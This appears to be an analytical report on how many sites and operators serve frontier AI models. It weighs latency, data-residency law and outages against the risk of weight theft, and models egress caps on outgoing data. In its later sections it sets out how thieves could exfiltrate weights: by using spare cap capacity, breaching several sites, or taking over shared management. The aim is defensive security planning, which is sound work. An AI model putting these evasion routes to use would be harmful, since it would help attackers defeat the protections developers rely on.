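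Microsoft is no longer OpenAI's only outside supplier of computing capacity. Since 2023, OpenAI has also signed contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon, although such contracts can cover training, serving or both. Developers and companies can also buy GPT models through clouds run by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. However, an OpenAI listing in a cloud's catalogue is weak evidence that the cloud holds secret weights, because OpenAI has also released open models that any cloud can download and offer.

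Google has the simplest arrangement for its Gemini models. It develops them, designs many of the chips they run on, and serves them from its own cloud. In the simple risk model, Google can have many sites but only one operator. It can therefore apply the same rules for staff, hardware and logging at every site without negotiating with a partner, whereas Anthropic would need Amazon and Google to agree to such rules. But a break-in to the systems that manage Google's whole fleet could expose Gemini at every site at once.

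### Government clouds and customers' own buildings

Government customers often want a model on machines that are further from the developer than an ordinary cloud region. Much of this work is unclassified. Anthropic directs organisations to Bedrock if they need FedRAMP High, IL4 or IL5. FedRAMP High is the strictest level of the American government's scheme for approving cloud services, and IL4 and IL5 are Defense Department levels for sensitive but unclassified information. Google Cloud says it also offers Claude for government use under FedRAMP High.

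These approvals are mainly meant to protect government data. They require background checks, access controls and monitoring, which also make it harder to steal weights from the same machines. But a government cloud can meet all the rules and still add another site and another group of administrators that the developer has to worry about.

Companies have also put frontier models on classified systems or announced plans to do so. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had put OpenAI's GPT-4 in a cloud for American intelligence agencies that was cut off from the internet. In November 2024, Anthropic, the software company Palantir and AWS announced that they would offer Claude to defence and intelligence agencies at IL6, the level for information classified as secret. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos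 National Laboratory in New Mexico, for use by nuclear weapons scientists.

A machine without an internet connection needs its own copy of the weights, because it can't send a request to one of the developer's sites. Supporting these machines therefore means keeping some copies outside those sites, however centralized the rest of the serving is. The developer also sees much less of how people use the model, and someone has to physically bring in each new version.

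The classified copy at Los Alamos may be safer than one in a busy commercial data centre, even though it is among the farthest from the developer. The laboratory has armed guards, staff with security clearances and decades of practice at keeping secrets from foreign states, and its isolated network removes most of the routes an online thief would try. An insider could still steal the copy, and the developer has no say in whom the laboratory hires.

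Google goes furthest in giving customers custody of the machines that run its models. In August 2025, it made Gemini generally available on the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud, which runs Google's cloud software on hardware in the customer's own building. "Air-gapped" means that the system works without any connection to Google or the public internet. Google, a partner company or the customer can operate it. A ministry can use Gemini on documents that must never leave its building, and Google doesn't have to build a data centre in that country.

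Google's planned product for running Gemini on customers' premises is an example of the sealed server from the earlier comparison of counts. The plans include confidential computing, which is supposed to hide the weights from whoever has the machine. If a customer broke that protection and stole the weights, Google might never find out.

### Fewer users for Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It gave the model to selected partners so they could find and fix such flaws (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic files for IPO*). Anthropic named about a dozen partners in its launch announcement and extended access to more than 40 other organisations.

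According to the announcement, participants could use the model through Anthropic's own service, Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. If Bedrock and Vertex AI worked in their usual way, Amazon and Google each ran a full copy of the weights, so limiting access to approved users did not keep the weights with a single operator. Anthropic could probably have served all fifty or so organisations from one well-guarded building instead of thirty regions, since they were looking for software flaws and could have tolerated slightly slower answers.

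The later Mythos models remain restricted, but more than one company operates them. Anthropic lists Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, each with limited availability, on the version of Claude for which Google runs inference. It lists no Mythos model for Claude Platform on AWS, even though it runs that service itself.

Limiting users protects against some dangers. Fewer people can misuse the model or collect its answers to train an imitation, and Anthropic can check who they are. With less demand, the operators also need fewer replicas. They may have kept those in one or two regions, but neither the user list nor the list of routes would show this. However, a thief who bribes a technician or takes over an administrator's account at a cloud company doesn't need to be an approved user. To keep such a thief away, Anthropic would also have had to limit where the model runs and who operates the machines, and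 some of its partners might then have had to send their unpatched code outside the clouds where they normally keep it.

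## Delay, data-location rules and outages as reasons to serve from many places

Some customers want quicker answers or have stricter obligations than the organisations that received Claude Mythos Preview. Their main reasons for wanting a model running nearby are shorter delays, rules on where their data may go, and protection against outages. These are good reasons for some customers, but sometimes a relay near the user, a change to a contract or a second distant site meets the need just as well without moving the weights.

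### How long the signal takes

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A signal to a data centre 10,000 km away therefore takes at least 50 milliseconds (ms) each way, so the round-trip time, from user to data centre and back, is at least 100 ms. Faster chips can't reduce this minimum. Actual times are longer because cables take indirect routes around continents and the equipment along the way adds a little delay.

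Microsoft publishes median round-trip times between its cloud regions. The table compares its June 2025 figures for the East US region, in Virginia, with the lowest possible times for the shortest routes over the Earth's surface.

| Region | Distance from Virginia | Floor | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany West Central (Frankfurt) | 6,600 km | 66 ms | 94 ms |
| Brazil South (São Paulo) | 7,700 km | 77 ms | 119 ms |
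| Japan East (Tokyo) | 10,900 km | 109 ms | 165 ms |
| UAE North (Dubai) | 11,400 km | 114 ms | 185 ms |
| South Africa North (Johannesburg) | 13,000 km | 130 ms | 219 ms |
| Central India (Pune) | 13,000 km | 130 ms | 241 ms |
| Australia East (Sydney) | 15,700 km | 157 ms | 201 ms |

The measured times are 1.3 to 1.9 times the floor. The route can matter more than the distance. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) compared two companies that rent out chips in Texas. Round trips took 80 to 100 ms with one and 200 to 400 ms with the other, which sent all its traffic through Virginia.

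Microsoft's figures also show that a few well-placed sites would shorten the longest delays. If Virginia were the only site, the Microsoft region with the longest delay would be Central India, at 241 ms. A second site in Washington State would bring Tokyo down to 100 ms but Central India only to 221 ms. With sites in Virginia, Frankfurt and Tokyo, the longest delay would be 165 ms, between Johannesburg and Frankfurt, and every region outside South Africa with published figures would be within 130 ms of a site. A developer that went from thirty sites to these three would therefore add at most about a sixth of a second to each exchange, on top of the existing delay from the user's own internet connection.

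### A chat answer

In a chat, users mostly notice the time to first token, which is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. AWS's *Bedrock + Mantle Benchmark Report* gives results for 25 models tested through 15 regions over about a day in mid-2026. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 2.16 seconds to its first token and 5.62 seconds to finish. The 165 ms round trip between Tokyo and Virginia would add 8 per cent to the first figure and 3 per cent to the second. Distance delays only the start of the answer, because the model sends each token as soon as it is produced and later tokens arrive at the usual rate.

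Other delays in the same service are larger. Opus 4.8 took 1.97 seconds to start answering through AWS's Virginia region and 2.60 seconds through its Ohio region, a few hundred kilometres away. AWS can process a request in a different region from the one that accepts it, so these figures don't compare two buildings, but distance probably explains little of the gap. For two models that AWS offers both ways, requests that could go anywhere in the world started in 1.62 seconds on average, against 1.90 seconds for requests confined to one broad area. (The text beside these figures calls worldwide routing slower, which the averages contradict.)

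Models also take longer to start answering longer prompts. Epoch AI, a research group, timed several 2026 models with their reasoning switched off. GPT-6 Sol took 1.32 seconds to start answering a prompt of about 50,000 tokens and 17.43 seconds for one of about 850,000. For the four models in the main comparison, lengthening a prompt of 100,000 tokens by 10,000 added between 0.07 and 0.22 seconds to the wait. Attaching one more long document may therefore delay an answer as much as sending the request across an ocean.

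The most capable models usually reason before they answer, so the delay caused by distance is almost irrelevant. In November 2026, the two highest-scoring entries in the main table of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* took 198 and 153 seconds to produce the first token of an answer. An extra 165 ms from distance would lengthen either wait by about a thousandth.

Distance matters more for small, fast models. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 0.44 seconds to first token in the AWS tests, so the same round trip would add more than a third to that delay. But small, fast models also tend to be the least worth stealing, and anyone can already download Maverick's weights.

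### A voice conversation

People in conversation typically leave only about 200 ms between turns, so a voice service has much less time to spare. Zhang and McDonald (2026) write in *How OpenAI delivers low-latency voice AI at scale* that a network that is too slow causes awkward pauses, clipped interruptions and a delay before the system detects that the user has cut in.

*SLA-Aware Distributed LLM Inference Across Device-RAN-Cloud* (2026) tested models on a cloud server in Mumbai against deadlines of half a second and one second. At best, 32.9 per cent of answers met the half-second deadline, while all met the one-second deadline. The misses came mainly from the long-distance connection and its occasional slowdowns. These rates apply only to the route tested, but they suggest that a voice service can run from a distant site if its users accept a pause of up to a second.

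Some users would accept a longer pause. Luke Curley, who has worked on audio at the chat company Discord, would rather wait an extra 200 ms for a spoken prompt to arrive accurately (quoted in Willison, 2026). He complains that browsers' real-time audio system does not resend lost sound.

Voice is still the best reason to keep weights near users, though they need not be the best model's weights. A small model nearby could handle the conversation and pass hard questions to a frontier model on another continent, playing a phrase such as "let me check" to cover the delay.

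### An agent that makes 200 calls

An AI agent works in a loop in which the model chooses an action, a program on the user's machine carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. If each call needs the result of the one before, an extra 150 ms per call adds 30 seconds over 200 calls.

The 30 seconds that distance adds to a run matter more the faster the model writes. According to Yu and Nathan (2026), in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API*, earlier OpenAI flagship models wrote about 65 tokens a second, while the specialised coding model GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark writes more than 1,000. Suppose that each call produces 300 tokens. At 65 tokens a second, the model spends about 15 minutes writing over the whole run, and the extra 30 seconds add 3 per cent to that time. At 1,000 tokens a second, it spends one minute writing, and the 30 seconds add 50 per cent.

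Developers have other ways to speed up such runs. OpenAI began keeping a single connection open for the whole run and storing the conversation in the server's memory, so that the agent sends only what is new. OpenAI says this makes runs with at least 20 tool calls up to roughly 40 per cent faster. According to InfoQ, the coding-tool company Cline tested the change and found runs about 15 per cent faster on simple tasks and 39 per cent faster on complex ones. Much of that gain comes from not reprocessing the same history, and would be available however far the agent is from the server.

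Keeping a connection open is especially useful over long distances. Setting up a new encrypted connection usually takes two round trips before the request can go out. With 150 ms round trips, an agent making 200 calls would spend 90 seconds on round trips if it opened a new connection for each call, compared with 30 seconds if it reused an open one.

A developer can avoid most of the crossings by running the agent's tools next to the model. If the agent writes and tests code in the same data centre, only the task and the finished work have to travel. This doesn't help an agent that edits files on a programmer's laptop or one that searches a bank's database in Frankfurt.

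### Sending requests to other continents

Several research groups have measured or simulated the effects of sending requests to other regions, usually in search of ways to save money, use fewer chips or cut carbon emissions.

In *WANSpec*, Martin and Dogar (2026) sent short prompts from seven AWS regions to Claude 3 Haiku in six, 40 times every 15 minutes, for three days in August 2025 and three more in January 2026. They collected more than 900,000 measurements. The nearest region was fastest for a typical request, but for users in London, Virginia and Oregon, the 95th-percentile delay was shortest when requests went to another continent. Connection times stayed steady, so the delay probably came from requests queuing for busy chips.

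Martin and Dogar also mapped where AWS sold each model. Bedrock operated in 30 regions, but only three offered Claude Opus 4.1, a top Anthropic model of 2025. Customers elsewhere had to send requests to a distant region or use a weaker model.

Pooling requests across continents can also save money. People in different time zones are busy at different hours, so a company that buys enough chips for each region's busiest hour leaves many idle the rest of the day. Xia, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *SkyLB*, placed copies of a small model in the United States, Europe and Asia and forwarded requests to another region when the local one was full, which cut the cost of serving by 25 per cent. They note that sending a request to another continent takes up to 200 ms, while a language model often takes seconds to answer. A few large sites serving the whole world would pool demand in the same way.

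Distance is one of several factors a routing system can weigh. In *GORGO*, Toniolo, Thorstenson and Dinesh (2026) put a router in Virginia and copies of an open model in Virginia, Frankfurt and Seoul. The router accounted for network delay, the queue at each copy, and how much of the conversation that copy already had in memory. On two days of test traffic, it lowered the 95th-percentile time to first token by 6.9 to 15.5 per cent compared with simpler rules. The model was small and its answers were short, so the network made up a larger share of the wait than it would for a frontier model.

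Three sites with too few chips would probably feel much slower to users than three that are merely far away. In *Dissecting the Carbon–SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving*, Topcu, Cim and colleagues (2026) simulated 16 data centres in four parts of the world, with round trips of 85 to 280 ms between them, and sent requests to wherever electricity was cleanest. Their best method cut carbon emissions by up to 60 per cent compared with spreading requests evenly, and on average 3 per cent of requests missed the limits on delay. They had relaxed the limit for the first token from two seconds to three, partly to allow for network delay. Under a cruder method, up to 55 per cent of requests missed the limits, mainly because it sent too many to the same data centres.

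### What a relay near the user can save

A company can shorten part of the delay by placing relays, or gateways, near its users. They need no AI chips and no weights.

When a user in Tokyo opens a new connection to a site in Virginia, two round trips set up the connection and a third carries the request and reply, so distance alone adds about 495 ms. A gateway in Tokyo, a 5 ms round trip from the user, cuts this to 180 ms if it keeps a connection to Virginia permanently open. The user connects to the gateway in 10 ms, and the request takes another 170 ms to reach Virginia and bring back a reply. The gateway saves almost nothing on the next request over the same connection, because the signal still has to cross the Pacific and return.

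OpenAI's voice service works similarly. Relays around the world receive audio near the user and send it over OpenAI's own network, which reduces lost data and uneven delays. Zhang and McDonald explain that the relays read only as much of each packet as they need to route it and don't decrypt the audio. A second kind of server decrypts the audio and passes it to the models, and it can also run without the weights. Zhang and McDonald give no figures for the time saved.

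A gateway can also reject faulty requests and return stored answers to repeated ones. But it can't produce a new answer, so any customer who needs one in well under 200 ms needs a model on the same continent.

### What the law says about location

If a bank's data may not leave Europe, a gateway in Frankfurt doesn't help when the model runs in Virginia, because the data must still go there to be processed. How often the law forbids such transfers is harder to establish than the round-trip time, partly because companies use "data residency" for several different obligations. Anthropic distinguishes between where a customer's prompts and answers are stored and where the model processes them. Only a rule about where processing happens requires weights in a particular country.

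| Rule | What it demands | Could a model abroad comply? |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | An accepted legal basis for sending personal data out of the European Economic Area | Yes, while the legal basis lasts |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (EU) | Contracts that tell banks and insurers in which countries a supplier processes data | Yes, if the contract names the country |
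| Reserve Bank of India's 2018 order on payment data | Storage only in India | Yes, if the foreign copy is deleted within a day |
| My Health Records Act (Australia) | No holding or processing of identifiable records abroad by the system's operators | No |

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, doesn't require anyone to process data in Europe. It restricts transfers to other countries but offers several ways to make them lawful. The simplest is a decision by the European Commission that the other country protects data adequately. Since July 2023, such a decision has covered American companies that join the Data Privacy Framework. Other companies can sign the Commission's standard clauses once they have checked that the other country's laws don't undermine them.

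This makes many transfers legal, but a business that depends on them is still at risk if the rules change. The EU's highest court struck down two earlier arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020. A lower EU court upheld the present one in September 2025, and its challenger appealed. A bank that processes everything in Frankfurt won't have to rebuild its systems if the courts change the rules again. Many customers who say they need European processing because of the GDPR are protecting themselves against such a change.

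Banks in the EU also have to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. Their contracts with technology suppliers must name the regions or countries where the supplier will process and store data, and the supplier must give notice before changing them. A contract that names Virginia can satisfy this rule. A service that may send a request to any country with free capacity has more trouble complying. Lyall and Li state that Google's global option for Claude, for example, comes with no data-residency guarantee. On this point, compliance would be easier with three fixed sites than with thirty that change.

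India's central bank ordered companies that run payment systems to store their payment data only in India. Its later guidance lets them process a payment abroad if they delete the foreign copy and bring the data back within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is sooner. A model hosted abroad could therefore check an Indian payment for fraud if its operator deletes any logs of the payment details by the same deadline.

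Australia has a strict rule for its national system of electronic health records. The organisations that run the system and its registered stores of records may not hold the records, or process the information in them, outside Australia. An AI service that read identifiable records for these organisations would therefore need a model in Australia. The rule covers only the national system, not everything that a doctor writes. HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, has no equivalent, and a hospital can lawfully use a cloud service abroad if it signs the required agreement and takes account of the risks.

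Laws that require local processing thus seem to cover fairly narrow kinds of data. There are other such laws, though, and no one has measured how much of the demand for frontier models falls under them.

### What encryption and contracts can settle

Encryption satisfies many rules about storage. A European hospital can keep a backup in the United States if it encrypts the files first and holds the only key in Europe, because nobody at the American site can read them.

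Encryption protects prompts less well than stored data. Operators encrypt prompts in transit, but the machines running the model have to decrypt them to produce an answer. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection regulators, made the same distinction in 2021. It accepted encrypted storage as a way to protect data in a country with intrusive surveillance laws, but said it could think of no effective technical protection where a cloud company there needs to read the data. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data are far too slow for a large model. Confidential computing, which hides data even from the machine's operator, might persuade some regulators, but it can't satisfy a data-location law like Australia's because it doesn't change where the machine is.

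Removing identifying details is sometimes enough to allow data to be processed abroad. The Board accepted transfers of data from which nobody abroad could identify a person, and the Australian act lets the national system's operator handle records overseas if they contain no identifying information. Software in the customer's own country could replace names and numbers with codes before sending a prompt, then restore them in the answer. This works better for a table of payments than for a doctor's notes, where a rare disease and a small town may identify the patient.

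Contracts are often stricter than the law, and customers and suppliers can change them. For example, the speech-technology company AssemblyAI resells several developers' models through a service that promises to keep requests in the EU. According to AssemblyAI's *Cloud Endpoints and Data Residency*, customers of this service can choose Claude and Gemini but not OpenAI's models, which AssemblyAI offers only through its American service. If Anthropic withdrew its newest model from Europe, the GDPR would still allow many of these customers to send their requests to the United States. But they would need their own clients' permission, and some might prefer to switch to Gemini. A developer that withdrew a model could therefore lose business, and it would lose the most if its competitors kept serving theirs from Europe.

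### Demands for domestic control

Some governments care more about who can give orders to a machine's owner than about where the machine is. American courts can require an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored in Paris. In June 2025, an executive of Microsoft's French business told a French Senate inquiry under oath that the company could not guarantee it would never have to give American authorities French citizens' data without France's agreement.

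France's SecNumCloud certificate, which the government expects for its most sensitive data, restricts a provider's ownership as well as where it keeps data. The provider must have its headquarters in the EU, keep customers' data there, and limit the share owned by shareholders from outside the EU. Serving a model from an ordinary Amazon or Microsoft region in Paris would therefore not qualify.

To satisfy such a customer, an American developer would have to let a European company run the model, which would add an operator as well as a site. The customer wants the machines beyond the reach of the American government, but RAND's SL5 facilities, the most secure proposed so far, would probably need that government's help. Adding a few sites to a list of three can't reconcile these aims. The developer could offer such governments a less capable model, or accept the risk for a few of them.

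Ordinary data-residency demands add fewer sites than their number suggests. With one site anywhere in the EU, a developer can promise EU processing to customers in all 27 member states. Promising local processing in the United States, the EU, Japan, India and Australia takes five sites. A developer that wanted only three could keep those in the United States, the EU and Japan, and offer its newest models to customers in India and Australia only where the law and their contracts allow processing abroad.

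### When one site fails

Data centres lose power, overheat, flood and catch fire. Li and Du (2026), in *HACO*, cite a cooling failure at Microsoft's West Europe region as an example of how local conditions can interrupt an AI service. Spare sites can protect against such faults, and Lyall and Li say one reason to use Google's multi-region option is that a region may be lost.

Adding a second site provides most of the protection against outages. Suppose each site is down 0.1 per cent of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. Two sites that fail independently will both be down for about 32 seconds a year, provided that either can carry the whole load. A third site reduces this to a small fraction of a second, so expanding to thirty makes no noticeable difference.

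Serving from more sites makes spare capacity cheaper. If one of two equal sites fails, the other has to do twice its normal work, so the developer needs 200 per cent of the chips it uses on an ordinary day. With three sites it needs 150 per cent, and with ten about 111 per cent. A developer could buy fewer spare chips if it slowed down free users or paused non-urgent work during an outage, but reliability is still expensive with few sites.

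It also makes distant users depend more on long cables. Li and Du mention damage to submarine cables in the Red Sea as another recent cause of slow service. When ships or anchors cut a cable, operators send the traffic by a longer route. A user in Mumbai would notice the delay if every request went to Frankfurt, but might not if the model ran in Mumbai. Having sites on both sides of a vulnerable route reduces this risk, which is one reason to put the third site in Asia rather than in another American state.

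### When every site has the same fault

Several of the largest outages of 2025 came from faulty software or settings, and extra sites offer little protection against these. On 12 June 2025, Google added a rule with some blank fields to the system that checks whether customers may use its cloud services. The system copied the rule to regions around the world within seconds, and programs in each region crashed when they read it. Google's machines still had power and working chips, but customers could not use many of the services on them. On 10 June, a routine operating-system update disconnected many of OpenAI's GPU servers from the network and disrupted ChatGPT.

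An AWS failure on 20 October 2025 shows how a local fault can spread. Two automatic processes interfered with each other and left an important database in the Virginia region without a network address. Most of the trouble stayed in that region and lasted for much of the day. But some AWS functions elsewhere, such as changes to users' permissions, also had problems because they relied on Virginia.

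If a fault shared by all sites stops the service for four hours a year, adding sites will not bring yearly downtime below four hours. Similarly, closing sites did not reduce the shared risk of theft in the simple risk model. An operator can lower both shared risks by separating its sites' control systems and installing each change at one site before the others. Testing an update at one site puts a third of capacity at risk if the operator has three sites, and a thirtieth if it has thirty. An operator with three sites can reduce that share by starting with a few machines at the first site.

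A second operator protects against the first one's mistakes. A customer who can reach Claude through both Amazon and Google may have been able to keep working when either cloud failed. The present arrangement has this advantage, but it also gives thieves a second company to attack. A single operator with three separately controlled sites would be somewhat less reliable but would give thieves fewer ways to get in.

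### Data centres within range of a war

In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, AWS reported that drones had hit two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates. A strike near one of its facilities in Bahrain also caused damage. The attacks damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to put out fires ruined more equipment. Two of the three zones in the UAE region were badly impaired. Cloud companies build a region's zones apart so that one accident won't stop them all, but this protects less well against an attacker who targets several.

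AWS advised customers in the area to move their work to other regions. Customers who had copies of their data and software elsewhere could recover quickly. A business whose data had to stay in the UAE could make only limited use of the region's spare zones, and it could not use a data centre in Frankfurt unless the authorities made an exception. A strict residency rule can therefore remove the protection that many sites are supposed to provide.

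The strikes give developers a reason to use more than one site and to choose the locations of the others carefully. AWS did not say whether the damaged buildings held a frontier model's weights. If one did, the files might survive on disks there while guards left and emergency crews came in, and only encryption would protect the weights.

Serving the whole world from a few sites also makes a model easier to shut down in a war. An enemy would need to destroy three sites instead of thirty, and those three would be hard to keep secret because of the electricity they use. Sites in the interior of the United States are out of reach of the drones that hit the Gulf, but not of a major power's missiles or saboteurs. A developer could keep an encrypted copy of the weights in a guarded vault far from all three sites, and the key somewhere else, so that an attack would interrupt the service without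 destroying the model.

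## Limits on outgoing data and the number of sites

A thief who breaks into a site over the internet, wherever it is, still has to get the weights out, and they are very large files. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed using their size as a defence. A site that answers questions in text sends out little data compared with the weights it holds, so the developer can put a hard cap, called an egress limit, on everything that leaves the site. Copying the weights over the network could then take weeks or months, even for a thief who controls every server inside.

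Rinberg (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, imagines a single wire out of the building that can carry at most 100 gigabytes a day, even for someone who completely controls the machines behind it. Rinberg thinks a program that enforces such a cap could have fewer than 200 lines, which would make it much easier to check than the rest of a data centre's software.

Unlike guards and fences, a cap on each site's outgoing data can protect the weights better when the developer spreads its traffic over more sites, because each site then needs to send out less.

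### Greenblatt's argument

A cap is practical only if a model's legitimate answers are small compared with its weights. Greenblatt gave several reasons to expect this.

1. **A top model writes a limited amount of text.** If customers were going to use it enormously, the developer would have done better to spend more on training it. A common rule for efficient training uses about 20 tokens per parameter. Greenblatt guessed from this that the number of tokens a top model writes would be roughly comparable to its number of parameters.
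2. **Only the answers leave.** Models read far more text than they write, and prompts travel inwards.
3. **Text compresses well.** Greenblatt hoped to squeeze answers to 0.1 bits per token. In a small test with old open models, Fabien Roger got below 1 bit, but 0.1 looked unlikely without further work.
4. **Total traffic is easy to measure.** A developer can count what crosses the boundary without making every server behind it secure.
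5. **A thief can't use the whole allowance unnoticed.** Customers need most of it for their answers and would complain if these stopped or turned to nonsense.

Greenblatt imagined a future GPT-6 with 100 TB of weights that writes a short book for every person on Earth. The books would total 800 trillion tokens, or about 10 TB at 0.1 bits per token, a tenth of the size of the weights. The assumed model size now looks far too large, at least for open models. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 TB, so the same books would be more than six times as large as the model.

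Greenblatt, who claimed no expertise in security, gave about a 25 per cent chance that caps could fairly cheaply force thieves to get past a site's physical security. He gave about a 60 per cent chance that compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence, even without a strong guarantee.

Greenblatt later found the idea somewhat less compelling because developers, OpenAI in particular, had begun releasing smaller models, whose weights take less time to send out under a given cap. But more of these models' output is reasoning, which counts in the idea's favour because the reasoning can stay inside the data centre and only the answer has to leave. One reader replied that models would start growing again in 2026.

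Even a perfect cap on outgoing data would not prevent every attack. An attacker could run the model inside the data centre without its safeguards, or shrink the weights before sending them. Greenblatt considered the first much less harmful than stealing the weights, and expected the second to reduce the amount of data sent by only a constant factor.

### Anthropic's caps since 2025

Anthropic announced caps of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the caps "preliminary" and treats them as more experimental than the company's other measures, which mostly follow established practice. Security systems can block traffic out of a protected area if it looks unusual.

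The caps were not yet low enough to do what Greenblatt had proposed. Anthropic expected that "over time" it would become very difficult for a thief who had already compromised much of its system to take the weights before anyone noticed. It has published no figure for the caps. Their first benefit was that Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems, and why, in order to set them.

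Anthropic's later descriptions of the caps are also modest. In February 2026, it wrote that they make stealing "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". It said its protections did not cover state attackers with new hacking methods, or insiders who can get access to systems that process the weights. Caps were still among the ten controls in its 186-page August report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is. Anthropic removed caveats on six of the ten from the public version without saying which six. It also expected theft to get harder to prevent as it added computing capacity from providers whose security varies.

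Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by the end of August it had also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. This rule controls where data may go, but a server that answers customers still needs an approved route out. A cap on how much data may leave matters most on that route.

It is unclear how far any of this applies to the copies that Amazon and Google run. In 2025, Anthropic required partners to have equivalent security and gave nine examples, including audit logs, code review by several people and protection against insiders. The list did not include caps on outgoing data, but it was not exhaustive.

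### Dividing the traffic between sites

Suppose a model's weights take up 1,000 GB and its customers need 800 GB of answers a day. If one site serves everyone, its cap on outgoing data must be at least 800 GB a day, and a thief who used the whole 800 GB each day could send out the weights in 1.25 days. If ten sites share the work equally, each needs a cap of 80 GB a day, and a thief at one of them would need 12.5 days. With thirty sites, the thief would need 37.5 days.

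In general, with N equal sites, weights of size W and total daily traffic D:

days to leak the weights from one site = N × W / D

The gain comes from dividing a fixed amount of traffic among more sites. A developer that opens new sites to serve more customers may have to keep the cap at each site the same. In that case, each new site is another place from which an attacker could steal the weights in 1.25 days.

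These inputs are roughly realistic, though nobody outside the companies knows the true values. Rinberg estimated that OpenAI sends out about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model takes up about 1 TB. The traffic estimate is based on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. Rinberg put those tokens at 500 GB, but at two bytes each they make 2 TB. Correcting this raises the estimate for OpenAI to 4 TB a day. The method also assumes that half of all tokens are answers. If the share is a tenth, as one commenter suggested, the corrected estimate falls to 0.8 TB.

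The same commenter estimated the daily output of Google's models, which were processing about a quadrillion tokens a month in July 2025. That would mean about 7 TB of answers a day, or 700 GB from each of ten data centres (the number ten was a guess). Allowing for growth since then, the commenter estimated 1 to 10 TB a day per data centre and 1 to 10 TB of weights, and Rinberg largely agreed. On those figures, if outgoing data were capped at just enough to carry the answers, a model's weights could still leave a single data centre in about a day, even with the work spread over ten.

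Sending speech instead of text would use up a limit on outgoing data much faster. A minute of speech contains about 150 words, which is less than a kilobyte of text. At 24 kilobits a second, a typical rate for voice calls, the same minute of audio takes up 180 kilobytes, about 200 times as much. A developer could send the text out and turn it into speech elsewhere, but this doesn't work for models that produce sound directly.

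### Spare capacity and busy sites

The ten-site example assumes that no site ever fails. If one does, the others have to serve its customers, so their caps need room for the extra traffic. The table uses the same 1,000 GB of weights and 800 GB of daily traffic. In the last two columns, each cap is high enough for the remaining sites to handle a failed site's traffic.

| Equal sites | Days to leak, no spare room | Days to leak, with room for one failure | Days if the thief uses only the spare room |
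|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | – | – |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 11.25 | 112.5 |
| 30 | 37.5 | 36.25 | About 3 years |

The cap protects no better with two sites than with one, because each site must be able to send all the outgoing data if the other goes down. With ten sites, allowing for outages weakens the protection only slightly.

The last column matters because of an objection to the 1.25-day figure. A commenter asked Rinberg whether anyone would fail to notice if every request to OpenAI went unanswered for 24 hours. A thief who uses the whole cap leaves no room for legitimate answers, which is hard to miss. At one of three sites, a thief who used only the spare capacity could take the weights in 7.5 days without delaying any answers, but would have to rely on nobody monitoring the total outgoing data.

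An operator could keep the everyday cap low and raise it only during an outage. But a thief who has taken over an administrator's account may be able to raise it too, and would have a reason to cause outages.

Ordinary peaks in traffic are less of a problem. Rinberg points out that standard methods allow short bursts while keeping the daily total fixed.

Uneven demand is more serious. If one of the ten sites handles 40 per cent of the traffic, it needs a cap of 320 GB, and a thief could take the weights from it in about three days. Taking them from any one of the nine quieter sites would take nearly 19 days, so a thief who can choose will choose the busy one. The largest site's share of traffic is therefore a better guide to the danger than the number of sites. Global endpoints add to the problem because they can raise a site's traffic sharply at short notice, and a tight cap would restrict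 that extra traffic.

### Thieves at several sites

Every site holds the same weights, so a thief inside several of them can take a different part from each. If two of ten sites are breached, the theft takes 6.25 days, half as long as with one. If all ten are breached, it takes 1.25 days, the same as if the developer had never divided the traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, in which 10,000 compromised servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights before any person can react.

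The extra days therefore depend on how independently the sites are run. A thief who takes over a management system shared by thirty sites can send out data under all thirty caps at once.

### When more sites help and when they hurt

More sites make a theft slower, but they also give thieves more places to break into. Which effect matters more depends on how fast the developer notices a theft.

Suppose that each site has a 1 per cent chance a year of a break-in over the network, and that defenders have a fixed chance each day of noticing and stopping a theft in progress. The sites are equal and independent and have no spare capacity. The percentages are invented.

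| Sites | Days to leak from one | Yearly chance of loss if defenders stop a theft with 5% chance per day | The same with 20% per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 3.75 | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 12.5 | 5.1% | 0.6% |
| 30 | 37.5 | 4.3% | 0.01% |

Defenders who are slow to detect a theft do best with one site. If they have a 5 per cent chance of detecting it each day, a thief has an even chance of going unnoticed for nearly two weeks, so the extra days a theft takes with more sites don't make up for the extra places to break in. With quick defenders, thirty sites almost eliminate this kind of theft. In the last column, three sites are worse than either one or ten, which is a problem for anyone who wants to keep the weights at a few sites and relies on caps alone.

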